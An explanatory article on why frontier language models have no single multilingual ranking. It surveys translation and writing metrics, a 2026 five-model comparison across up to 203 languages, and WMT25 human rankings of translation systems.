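# Why frontier language models have no single multilingual ranking

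## What does it mean to score a model across many languages?

Multilingual evaluation means testing a language model in more than one human language. A tester runs the model on a benchmark in each language and records the scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most interest is in frontier models, the most capable general language models at the time of a comparison. Developers often sum up the results in one figure, usually an average over translated exam questions, and readers use that figure to rank the models. The underlying scores measure quite different things, so they may not support a single ranking.

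### The three-way table

The results of any such comparison fit into a table with three directions: the model, the language and the task family, which is a group of tests that ask for the same kind of work, such as translation or code. Write y(m, l, t) for the score of model m in language l on task family t. All the scores of one model, set out by language and task family without averaging, make up its capability profile. (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, speak of a "structured capability profile".) A headline score is a single number offered as a summary of the profile, normally a weighted average:

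H(m) = Σ w(l, t) · y(m, l, t), where the weights w add up to 1.

Equal weights are still a choice of weights. They make stories in Icelandic count for as much as code requested in Spanish.

A slice is any part of a test set with its own reported score, such as one language, one group of languages, or one type of text. Slices can be finer than the cells of the table. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports separate scores for groups of languages and for types of text, including academic abstracts and informal writing. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from Cohere, gives a good reason to split scores that finely, warning that high quality in one domain does not guarantee high quality in another, even within the same language.

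Real tables also have missing scores. Mukherjee and colleagues tested stories, dialogue, translation and code in 203 languages but long-form writing in only 141, because their writing benchmark did not cover the rest. The units differ between task families, so averaging across families means adding percentages of correct answers, degrees of textual overlap and error counts.

### Exam questions and mathematics

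Exam benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, mostly on school and university subjects. Cohere's *Global MMLU*, a human-verified benchmark based on the English exam set MMLU, covers 42 languages. Mathematics benchmarks require the model to work out an answer instead of choosing one. The best known, MGSM, has 250 grade-school word problems in each language, and its languages range from Spanish and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu (Fu and Liu, 2025, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*). Both kinds of benchmark measure accuracy, the share of answers that match the key. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, and one answer on MGSM changes the score for a language by 0.4 percentage points.

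An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model got a question wrong because of weak Slovenian, weak arithmetic or a broken question. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found broken questions in exam and mathematics sets that DeepL had translated into European languages. In one Slovenian problem, feet had become metres, which ruins the calculation. In a French ethics question, "Wrong" had become "Faux" ("false"), which turned a moral judgement into a factual one. After controlling for each item's result in English and for faults in the English original, they found that translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points. When they estimated what the scores would be without those errors, the scores changed more than the ranking of the models did. This suggests that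 bad translation is a poor explanation for one model overtaking another, at least in the European languages they studied.

Sets like these are translated benchmarks. A native benchmark is written in the language itself, for instance from local school examinations. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,024 studies and found that 61.4% of the benchmarks were not translations. It also found that scores on the native Chinese exam set CMMLU correlated with human judgements of the models at 0.68, compared with only 0.47 and 0.49 for translated equivalents. That gap is large, but it may not hold for other languages. Translation does have one advantage, which is that every language gets the same items, so a lower score in Thai than in German cannot come from a harder syllabus. With native exams it can, so the safe comparison is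 between models within one language.

### Translation

Translating from a language into English depends mostly on understanding that language, while translating into it also requires writing it, so testers report the two directions separately. Both are hard to score because, as *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) notes, the set of correct translations is large and usually unknown.

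The cheapest scores compare the output with a reference, a translation that a person has made of the same text. One of them is chrF++, from Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*. Precision P is the percentage of short sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the percentage of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. The two combine as

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), with β = 2,

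which gives recall twice the weight of precision. The sequences are runs of one to six characters, single words and pairs of words. Character runs help with languages that have many word endings, since two forms of a word still share a stem.

Suppose the reference is "The doctor arrived late." The correct translation "The physician did not come on time" shares one word with it, while the wrong translation "The doctor arrived early" shares three of its four words. On single words alone, the formula gives the correct translation 22 out of 100 and the wrong one 75. The wrong translation still scores higher when the formula also counts the character runs and word pairs.

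Trained metrics are meant to measure more than wording. COMET, for example, is a multilingual language model trained to predict the score a human grader would give, from the source text, the output and the reference. Such metrics agree with human graders much better than word matching does, but COMET has no built-in check on the language of the output. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacing Russian translations with Ukrainian ones lowered the average score only from 0.853 to 0.797, and that even empty lines scored 0.316. The paper recommends a separate language check that sets the score of such outputs to zero. It also reports that COMET learns the score distribution of its training data, in which the average human score varies from 0.51 to 0.91 with the translation direction, so equal COMET scores in two languages need not mean equal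 quality.

Human reference translations are no longer a safe standard. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) looked at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, where annotators grade the human reference along with the machine output. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Kim and colleagues also deliberately corrupted references by replacing names with other names. Two strong trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, scored the output higher against the corrupted version in about a quarter of segments, and chrF did so in 98%. The last figure is odd, since a swapped name ought to make the match worse, and the way the team built the test may be partly responsible. Still, the swaps reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine translation systems, so flawed references can change the systems' ranking as well as their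 scores.

Researchers still check all these scores against human grading. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professionals mark each error, name its category and rate its severity. In the scheme that Freitag and colleagues settled on, the penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to annotate. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues introduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), drops the categories. The annotator marks major and minor errors and then rates the passage from 0 to 100. In one of their examples, the German translation of a sentence about transplanting collards, kale and chard mentioned cabbages and lard, and it scored 17.

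MQM points add up with length, so repeating a faulty text doubles its penalty. Scores also depend heavily on who marks the errors. On the same English–German translations, one MQM team marked 3.37 errors per segment and another marked 0.53. Yet the two teams put 95% of the system pairs in the same order, and ESA matched that. The harder problem is that MQM needs trained experts, and for many low-resource languages (those with little digital text or labelled data) there may be none to hire. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version of ESA that shows annotators several translations side by side. With three on the screen, the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54, and annotators agreed with each other somewhat better.

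### Open-ended writing

Stories, conversations and long-form pieces have no answer key and no useful reference text to compare them with. The simplest score is language retention, the share of outputs in the language the user asked for. Mukherjee and colleagues measure it with GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text. Retention is useful because models sometimes answer in the wrong language, but it doesn't measure quality. A fluent Swahili story would pass even if it wrongly put the port of Mombasa on the shore of Lake Victoria.

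To score quality, researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers one at a time or picks the better of two. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes biases known from English, where judges favour answers for their position in the prompt, for their length, or because the judge itself produced them. Strong judges still agree with people more than 80% of the time in English. The survey found 650 papers on LLM judges but only 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those used a single judge.

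Fu and Liu tested whether judges are consistent across languages. They gave five models correct answers to the same questions in different languages, 25 in all, so a consistent judge would return the same verdict each time. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Judges were least consistent in low-resource languages. The average probably overstates the inconsistency, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same. One judge accepted 93% of the correct translations and still had a kappa of 0.13. The judges also date from 2024 or earlier. If a judge is harsher in Telugu than in German, scores in the two languages can't be compared, but the ranking of models within Telugu still holds if the judge is equally harsh on all of them.

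Rankings based on user votes don't need a machine grader. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people read replies from two models and choose the one they prefer. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into an ability score for each, correcting for unequal opponents. Zouhar and colleagues note in their paper on contrastive ESA that the resulting ranking is harder to interpret than a plain average. The method also assumes that all the models can be placed on a single scale. Voters can penalize only the mistakes they notice, which is a serious limit when they have asked for a translation into a language they cannot read.

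### Code

In a multilingual code test, the model reads a task description in a language such as Bengali and has to return a working program. Mukherjee and colleagues use the benchmark mHumanEval, ask for Python, and record whether the code parses, meaning that it is grammatical Python, and whether it passes unit tests. These tests run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. They would catch a sorting program that always returns zero, even though it parses. But unit tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and they don't check whether the explanation around the code is in readable Bengali.

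The phrase "multilingual code benchmark" causes some confusion because people also use it for tests in several programming languages, such as Python, Java and Rust, with all tasks worded in English. These tests don't measure a model's Bengali. Wu and colleagues excluded programming languages from their survey.

### Resource classes

Some languages have far more data than others. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six resource classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a proxy for unlabelled text.

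| Class | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

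The classes group languages by how much data they have, regardless of how many people speak them. Joshi and colleagues begin by comparing two national languages. One has 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other has 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. The counts are now six years old. The classes also don't account for how closely languages are related, which may matter a good deal. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model with excellent Spanish and Portuguese might follow an instruction in Mirandese, a close relative, and still write it badly.

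### When one model is above another

In a table of scores, one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every slice and better on at least one. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Translation into Swahili | Stories in Swahili | Code requested in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 90 |

A dominates B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is ahead on translation and stories and C is ahead on code. B and C are also incomparable. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of models cannot be placed above or below each other. A headline score ranks every pair anyway, and the order can depend on the weights. With equal weights, C comes first, at 71.7 against 70 for A. If translation counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A leads by 72.5 to 68.75. No set of non-negative weights puts B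 above A.

Dominance gets harder to show with every added slice. Suppose one model really is better than another on every slice, and each slice has a 95% chance of showing it. The chance that 20 independent slices all show it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A single reversal in a large table is therefore weak evidence that two models have different strengths.

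## Is there one best multilingual model? A comparison of five models

In May 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues at George Mason University published a test of five models from five developers in up to 203 languages. They concluded that there is "no single multilingual ordering". GPT-5.4 scored highest on translation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the most working code, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite most reliably answered in the requested language when that language had very little data.

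The test is part of a position paper. Its main argument is that models are multilingual by accident, because developers train them on web text that happens to contain many languages. The team describes the paper as neither an exhaustive survey nor an explicitly empirical one, so readers have reason to check how much the figures can support.

### What the models had to do

The other two models were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B. Anyone can download the weights of these two, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs private.

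Mukherjee and colleagues wrote their instructions in English and translated them into 202 other languages with NLLB-200, an open model. One instruction was to write a story of four to six sentences that would suit the culture of the language's speakers. In another, the user posed as a learner who wanted to practise the language in conversation. The models also translated short texts into and out of English, and wrote Python programs from task descriptions.

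For long-form writing, the team used PolyWrite, a set of open-ended writing prompts that *EMMA-500* (2024) introduced together with a model trained for underrepresented languages. One prompt is to write an email asking a former professor for career advice. PolyWrite is available in 240 languages, 141 of which are also in the main collection.

The study scored stories, conversations and long-form pieces only on whether they stayed in the intended language, using GlotLID. Translations received this score and a chrF++ score. For code, the study measured the share of programs that parsed and the share that passed their unit tests. It therefore measures quality only in translation and code.

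The story and translation prompts also told the model to reply "unable to perform this task" if it could not comply. Across stories, conversations, translation and code, models usually attempted more than 94% of the requests, and often more than 98%. Only Llama and Qwen refused with any regularity. When a model failed, it nearly always produced something wrong, such as a story in another language or a program that didn't work.

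### The scores

The table gives the main results. Translation scores run from 0 to 100, and the other columns are shares between 0 and 1.

| Model | Translation into English | Translation from English | Code that works | Code that parses | Long-form retention, class 1 | Long-form retention, class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.46 | 35.44 | 0.760 | 0.994 | 0.883 | 0.739 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.11 | 29.95 | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.908 | 0.868 |
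| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.29 | 30.96 | 0.645 | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.893 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.34 | 27.58 | 0.651 | 0.987 | 0.864 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 31.06 | 24.99 | 0.594 | 0.869 | 0.713 | 0.765 |

GPT-5.4 leads translation in both directions, by about 4.5 points from English and by more than 14 points into English. The order of the other models changes with the direction. Qwen comes last from English but third into English, within a tenth of a point of Claude. All these scores are low, partly because the collection contains so many small languages. Of the 141 languages in the long-form test, 82 belong to resource classes 0 and 1, the two with the least data. GPT-5.4's lead may be quite different in German or Japanese.

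In code, Claude is almost ten percentage points ahead of GPT-5.4. Nearly every program from the top four models parses, so the differences between those four come from programs that run but give wrong results. Qwen is last, and 13% of its programs don't parse. Of those that do, 68% pass, slightly more than the 66% for Gemini and Llama, so Qwen may rank last partly because its answers are badly formatted.

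The five models scored similarly on stories and conversations, and most of the output was in the right language. They were also close on long-form writing in well-resourced languages. All five reached the top of the scale in class 5 and scored similarly in classes 2 to 4. Their scores differed clearly only in classes 0 and 1.

GPT-5.4, the best translator, falls to fourth place in class 0, behind Gemini, Claude and Qwen. But that class contains only 14 of the 141 languages. Failing completely in one of them would lower a model's score by seven percentage points, so the 15-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is equivalent to complete failure in about two languages. Qwen, oddly, does better in class 0 than in class 1, so the amount of data on a language evidently doesn't fully determine how well a given model will stay in it.

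### The partial order

Mukherjee and colleagues name only the leader in each task, but their table also shows whether any model dominates another across all six columns.

| Pair | Columns won by each | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude | 2 and 4 | Incomparable |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini | 4 and 2 | Incomparable |
| GPT-5.4 and Llama | 6 and 0 | GPT-5.4 dominates |
| GPT-5.4 and Qwen | 5 and 1 | Incomparable |
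| Claude and Gemini | 3 and 2, with one tie | Incomparable |
| Claude and Llama | 6 and 0 | Claude dominates |
| Claude and Qwen | 6 and 0 | Claude dominates |
| Gemini and Llama | 4 and 2 | Incomparable |
| Gemini and Qwen | 5 and 1 | Incomparable |
| Llama and Qwen | 4 and 2 | Incomparable |

One model dominates the other in three of the ten pairs. No model dominates GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini, so dominance doesn't rank these three against each other. Gemini dominates no other model, not even Llama. These relations stay the same without the parsing column, which partly repeats the one for working code.

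Several of these comparisons depend on tiny differences, and the paper gives no error margins for its scores. Claude dominates Qwen only because it is 0.05 chrF++ points ahead in translation into English. Gemini fails to dominate Llama because it scores 0.006 lower on working code, or about one item in the shared set of 203. Even the case for placing Gemini beside Claude is weak. Claude wins by 21 percentage points on working code, whereas Gemini's two wins are by one chrF++ point in translation from English and by 2.5 percentage points in class 0 retention.

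The comparison between GPT-5.4 and Claude is much more reliable. GPT-5.4 leads by 5.5 and 14.4 points in translation, while Claude leads by 9.5 points in working code and 12.9 in class 0 retention. If those figures measure what they appear to, neither model ranks above the other overall.

### Which languages do the models list?

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the languages each model lists as supported with the languages it can write. They asked each model for its list in 20 English phrasings. One was a plain request for a list with language codes, and another presented the question as part of a procurement process. For every language on every list, they asked the model to write a sentence and ran it through GlotLID. They counted the language as confirmed if GlotLID recognized the sentence as that language.

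| Model | Listed all 20 times | Listed at least once | Confirmed all 20 times | Confirmed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 25 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 33 | 140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 9 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 1 | 134 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 7 | 35 |

Between 25% and 28% of the languages that GPT-5.4, Claude and Llama listed failed the check. The lists also changed greatly with the wording. Llama named 183 languages in total, but English was the only one it named all 20 times. This is a strict measure, however, because a single short answer rules out every language it omits.

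Each model was also asked whether it could write or speak each language in its own confirmed set. The share of yes answers was 99.5% for GPT-5.4, 95.6% for Gemini, 88.9% for Claude, 70.0% for Qwen and 64.0% for Llama. Scores were lower for naming the language of a given sentence, ranging from 55.7% for Qwen to 73.9% for Gemini. These percentages don't rank the models, because each model was tested on its own set of languages, with 17 in Gemini's and 140 in Claude's.

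At least two of the five developers publish a list of supported languages, although a footnote in the paper states that no major provider does. Google Cloud's *Google models* names 109 languages that all Gemini models "can understand and respond in", about six times as many as Flash-Lite listed at most. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* names 12 languages for Llama 4, far fewer than the model listed. Meta also reports that it trained Llama 4 on 200 languages, so the 12 are presumably the ones it is willing to vouch for. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen 3.5, advertises support for 201 languages and dialects, but the model listed at most 41. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for 14 languages besides English but no full list.

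Models' own lists thus err in both directions, which makes sense if a model has no record of its training data and has to guess. Deployment can also change the answer. Meta suggests a system prompt (a standing instruction from an application's developer) stating that Llama 4 speaks those 12 languages. With that prompt, Llama's list would probably have varied much less.

A model may be able to read a language that it can't write, as Mukherjee and colleagues point out about Mirandese. Some of the apparent contradictions they print are therefore compatible answers. For example, Claude answers that it can't write or speak Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, and then correctly translates an Acehnese sentence into English. Llama does the same with Welsh.

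Some of the other cases have technical faults. GPT-5.4's apparent denial of Tagalog was a response to a question about whether it could write or speak "Q34057", a database code that should have been replaced with the language's name. The sentence Qwen translated after denying that it knew Banjar was ordinary Indonesian mislabeled as Banjar. Albanian is missing from Claude's list of confirmed languages, but Claude may well have claimed it and had its sentence rejected by GlotLID. These faults weaken the individual contradictions as evidence, but they don't affect the main finding that the lists are unstable.

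### A budget model among flagships

Google's entry in the comparison was one of its cheapest models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), the official description of the model, calls it fast and cost-efficient but less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study has no result for Pro, so it doesn't show whether Google's best model would also have trailed in code or would have overtaken GPT-5.4 in translation.

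Some evidence suggests that a stronger Gemini would have done well. Qwen published a table comparing Qwen 3.5 with five rivals, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro leads on six of the eight multilingual benchmarks. On one of the six, a translation test covering 55 languages, it scores 80.7, against 79.7 for Claude and 78.8 for GPT-5.2. The models are slightly older than those in the George Mason study, and the margins in translation are small. Most of the eight benchmarks are exams or similar tests with fixed answers, and none measures code requested in many human languages. Still, Qwen competes with Google, so its table is unlikely to be biased toward Gemini, and the results are much closer to a single ranking than anything in the study.

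### Machine-translated instructions

A model may fail a task in Fon, a West African language, because it is weak in Fon or because the instruction was poorly translated. To check the translations, Mukherjee and colleagues scored 1,010 instructions, five for each of the 202 languages, with CometKiwi, a trained metric that estimates translation quality without a reference translation. The average score was 0.488 in class 0 and 0.591 in class 1, compared with about 0.81 in classes 3 and 4. The instructions were worse in the languages where the models also did worst.

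The team then found that, within classes 0 and 1, the models did only slightly better in languages with better instructions. The correlation was 0.34 for conversations, 0.28 for stories, 0.26 for translation into English, 0.21 for code and 0.04 for translation from English. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 11% of the variation between languages. The team concludes that bad instructions add noise but don't explain the whole gap between large and small languages.

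That is a reasonable conclusion, though the correlations may understate the true effect, because CometKiwi is probably least reliable in these languages and measurement errors usually pull correlations towards zero. The published examples also show instructions in the wrong language. The Acehnese one is in Indonesian, apart from the sentence to translate, and the Bugis one stayed in English.

The long-form prompts did better in a separate check. Translated back into English, they scored about 92 on chrF++ against the originals in both class 0 and class 1. This check can also miss errors, because a prompt the translator had left in English would match the original perfectly. Translation problems matter less for the order of the models than for the size of their scores. All five models received the same instructions, so a bad instruction can change the order only if some models cope with it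 better than others.

### The limits of language retention

Gemini leads in class 0 at staying in the language, a measure that ignores writing quality. The study does not show that Gemini writes better than GPT-5.4 in any language.

GlotLID also makes mistakes. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran it on reference texts in known languages, it gave exactly the right label to 81.4% of the samples across 201 languages. Some of the misses were harmless disagreements over the name of a dialect or script, which affected about 13 languages. Even a model that wrote perfectly in every language would have lost some of its claimed languages in the confirmation test, so part of the gap between listed and confirmed languages comes from the tool.

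For long-form writing, the audit is more reassuring in one respect, because GlotLID did not do worse in the smallest languages. It recognized 90.0% of the reference samples in class 0 and 88.5% in class 1. But it recognized the best models' output about as often. Gemini scored 89.3% in class 0, and both Gemini and Claude scored 90.8% in class 1, so these scores give little basis for ranking one above the other. The comparison with the reference samples is rough, since long pieces are probably easier to identify. GPT-5.4, Llama and Qwen scored too far below 90% in class 0 for GlotLID's errors to explain the whole gap.

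### An older model with a higher score

Mukherjee and colleagues' most puzzling result comes from an earlier comparison of smaller models, reported in an appendix. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.79 in translation into English, 11 points above GPT-5.4, the leader of the main table, and nearly twice the 29.29 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

A decline of that size between two Google models is hard to believe. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* describes the newer model as matching Gemini 2.5 Flash in key areas, and Google DeepMind's own results put it slightly ahead on multilingual exam questions, with 88.9% against 86.6%. The main table is also odd because Gemini and Llama both score lower when translating into English than when translating from it, although translating into English is usually easier for a language model.

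One possible cause is the wording of the request. Unlike the code prompt, which specifies code only, the translation prompt has no instruction to return only the translation. In the paper's Acehnese example, Claude's reply identifies the language and introduces a translation before giving it: "Today is Nin's first day of school." If the scoring program counts the whole reply, the extra words lower the precision. If the reference were "Today is Nin's first day at school," the translation alone would score 86 by the chrF++ formula applied only to single words, but 68 with a nine-word introduction. A model that returned only the translation would then have a large advantage without translating any better.

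This is a conjecture, and other explanations are possible. The team may have changed the test between the two comparisons, and the settings may also have differed. Qwen 3.5 runs in thinking mode by default, which means it writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and Flash-Lite has four thinking levels from minimal to high. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report which settings they used. Whatever the cause, the scores for translation into English seem to reflect something besides translation skill.

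If we delete the column for translation into English, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini remain incomparable, and the only change to the partial order is that Gemini now dominates Qwen. But the fault may also affect translation from English. If we delete both translation columns, Claude dominates every model except Gemini, which leads it by 2.5 percentage points in class 0 retention. The claim that these models have no single order therefore rests largely on GPT-5.4's translation scores, the part of the study with the clearest sign of a fault.

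### Newer models

The study can't show which model to choose today, because all five models have been superseded. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two successors to GPT-5.4, released in November 2026. Anthropic now reports its language scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a set of benchmarks from a translation company, includes Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

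Mukherjee and colleagues found the same general pattern in two generations of models. In the smaller, older set, the order again changed with the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well at translating into English but was very weak at producing working code. The smallest open models fell furthest behind in long-form writing. In class 0, Llama 3.2 1B stayed in the requested language only 49% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 3B did so 21% of the time.

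The gaps between languages may have narrowed since then, at least for the strongest models. Anthropic reports that on translated exam questions, Claude Fable 5.2 achieves 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, the weakest of the 14 languages in its table. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 achieves 87.0%. Exam questions don't test whether a model can write an email in Yoruba, so repeating the long-form test could still reveal differences between the newest models.

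## Does the best translator stay the best across language pairs and judges?

The George Mason study ranked translators with chrF++, and some of its scores look faulty. Human judgement is a better test. The WMT conference runs an annual competition whose official ranking is based on professional annotators' judgements. In the 2025 round (WMT25), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the machine systems, alone or jointly, in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Automatic metrics had put a different system first in 15 of the 16.

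### How WMT ranks translation systems

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. People judged the translations for about half of the pairs. Research teams and companies entered 36 systems. The organisers added the other 24, mostly general language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and gave all the language models the same plain instructions.

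The texts were new and deliberately hard. The English ones included newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, automatic transcripts of YouTube clips and two chapters of an amateur story. For the news, social and speech texts, a model estimated from the source alone how difficult each document would be to translate, and the organisers kept the hardest. Language models received whole documents, but if a model lost the paragraph breaks, the organisers sent it the paragraphs one at a time. They did this for about a third of Claude's material but only 3% of GPT-4.1's, which may have left Claude with less context.

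Human grading is expensive, so automatic metrics were first used to narrow the field to about 18 systems per language pair. A system that people would have rated highly could therefore miss human grading if its metric scores were low. In most pairs, each translated segment received two ESA ratings. For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, professional translators graded the translations with MQM instead.

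To rank the systems, the organisers test whether each pair's scores differ significantly at the 5% level. Each system gets a range of ranks, which extends up and down the list from its own place and stops before the first system whose score differs significantly from its own. Systems with overlapping ranges form a cluster.

Two systems in the same cluster can still differ reliably. In Czech–Ukrainian, Gemini scored 92.9, GPT-4.1 scored 92.1, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small translation model built on Tencent's Hunyuan, scored 91.8. Gemini differs reliably from Shy, but GPT-4.1 doesn't differ reliably from either, so all three are in the first cluster. In English–Chinese, a chain of such overlaps puts second through eighteenth place in one cluster, with scores from 88.2 down to 75.7.

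### The human ranking of 2025

The table gives human scores for three frontier models and the professional reference translation. The last column lists the machine systems in the highest cluster that contains a machine. The bottom two rows show MQM penalties, so scores nearer to zero are better.

| Language pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Human | Leading machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
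| English–Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 78.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| English–Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 82.1 | Algharb |
| English–Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 89.2 | Gemini, Algharb, Mistral Medium, Wenyiil, GPT-4.1 |
| English–Italian | 79.4 | 79.0 | 72.1 | – | Gemini, GemTrans, GPT-4.1, Shy |
| English–Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.9 | 85.6 | 87.3 | Gemini, Algharb, Wenyiil |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.9 | 92.1 | 89.1 | 90.1 | Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy |
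| Czech–German | 90.7 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 82.8 | Gemini |
| English–Czech | 88.7 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 84.5 | Gemini |
| English–Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 70.5 | Gemini |
| English–Serbian | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 88.7 | Gemini |
| English–Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 83.1 | Gemini |
| English–Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 87.5 | Gemini |
| English–Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 92.6 | Gemini |
| English–Maasai | 9.8 | – | 7.7 | 9.6 | Gemini |
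| Japanese–Chinese | −4.4 | −6.2 | −5.9 | −3.5 | Gemini |
| English–Korean | −2.7 | −3.3 | −3.4 | −1.9 | Shy, Gemini |

Among the machine systems, Gemini ranks first alone in nine pairs and shares first place in five. The order of the three frontier models is nearly the same across pairs. Gemini scores above Claude in 15 of the 16 pairs and above GPT-4.1 in 13 of the 15 where both have a score, and GPT-4.1 scores above Claude in 12 of 15. The gaps between them vary far more than the order. Claude is only 1.9 points behind Gemini in Czech–German but almost 30 behind in Icelandic.

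Gemini had the advantage of running in thinking mode. It produced 16.4 million tokens (word pieces) of output, compared with 3.5 million each for GPT-4.1 and Claude, and cost an estimated $251, compared with $32 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues write that they can't tell how much the thinking helped. The ranking compares the models as the organisers ran them, and a Claude or GPT model with thinking switched on might have come closer.

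Gemini's win in Maasai means little, because it scored only 9.8 out of 100 and the professional translation scored 9.6. Many systems wrote Swahili, an unrelated language, instead of Maasai, but that can't explain the human translation's low score. The four annotators also barely agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.17), so the references or the grading may be at fault.

Gemini also beat the professional translation in eight pairs and tied with it in Korean. WMT's agencies don't revise these translations as heavily as a publisher would, and revision seems to matter a lot. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) automatically ranks the 2026 entries, giving post-edited human translations an average rank of 1.3 and those written from scratch 13.3. But FACET might simply rank polished text higher, and the paper leaves that question to human judges.

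Scores varied widely by type of text. The top system usually did best on the story and worst on speech, which contained transcription errors. In Estonian, it scored 96.8 on the story and 71.0 on speech. Gaps of this size are much larger than most of those between the leading systems, so a competition with more speech and less fiction could have ranked the systems differently if some handle faulty transcripts better than others. The story was also a single text that had not gone through the selection for difficulty, so its high scores are weak evidence about literary translation in general.

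### Does a second human judge agree?

A machine translation researcher regraded nine of the Serbian translations for each of 40 documents. Gemini scored higher than the human translation in both the official round and the regrade. The order lower down was less stable, as Claude and an online translation service scored notably worse than in the official round. UvA-MT, an entry from the University of Amsterdam, probably deserved a better official score. It had written nearly everything in Latin script instead of the requested Cyrillic, and some official annotators had marked every word as an error.

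The researcher also marked passages that were exceptionally idiomatic. GemTrans, a translation model built on Google's open Gemma 3, did best, with 5.7% of its words in such passages, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation and around 3.5% for Gemini. GemTrans also made many grammatical errors, which is why it ranked in the middle of the official table. A reader who cares most about natural phrasing could reasonably rank these systems differently from one who counts mistakes, although one person's opinion of 40 documents is weak evidence.

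### Where Gemini lost

In Egyptian Arabic, Gemini scored 16.4 points below GPT-4.1 and 13.4 below Cohere's Command A. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because the three annotators agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.96). Kocmi and colleagues report that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, when asked for Egyptian. This probably explains why Shy scored only 3.2, and may explain part of Gemini's deficit. If so, the scores reflect how well systems followed the instruction as much as how well they translated, though both abilities matter to a user who needs Egyptian Arabic.

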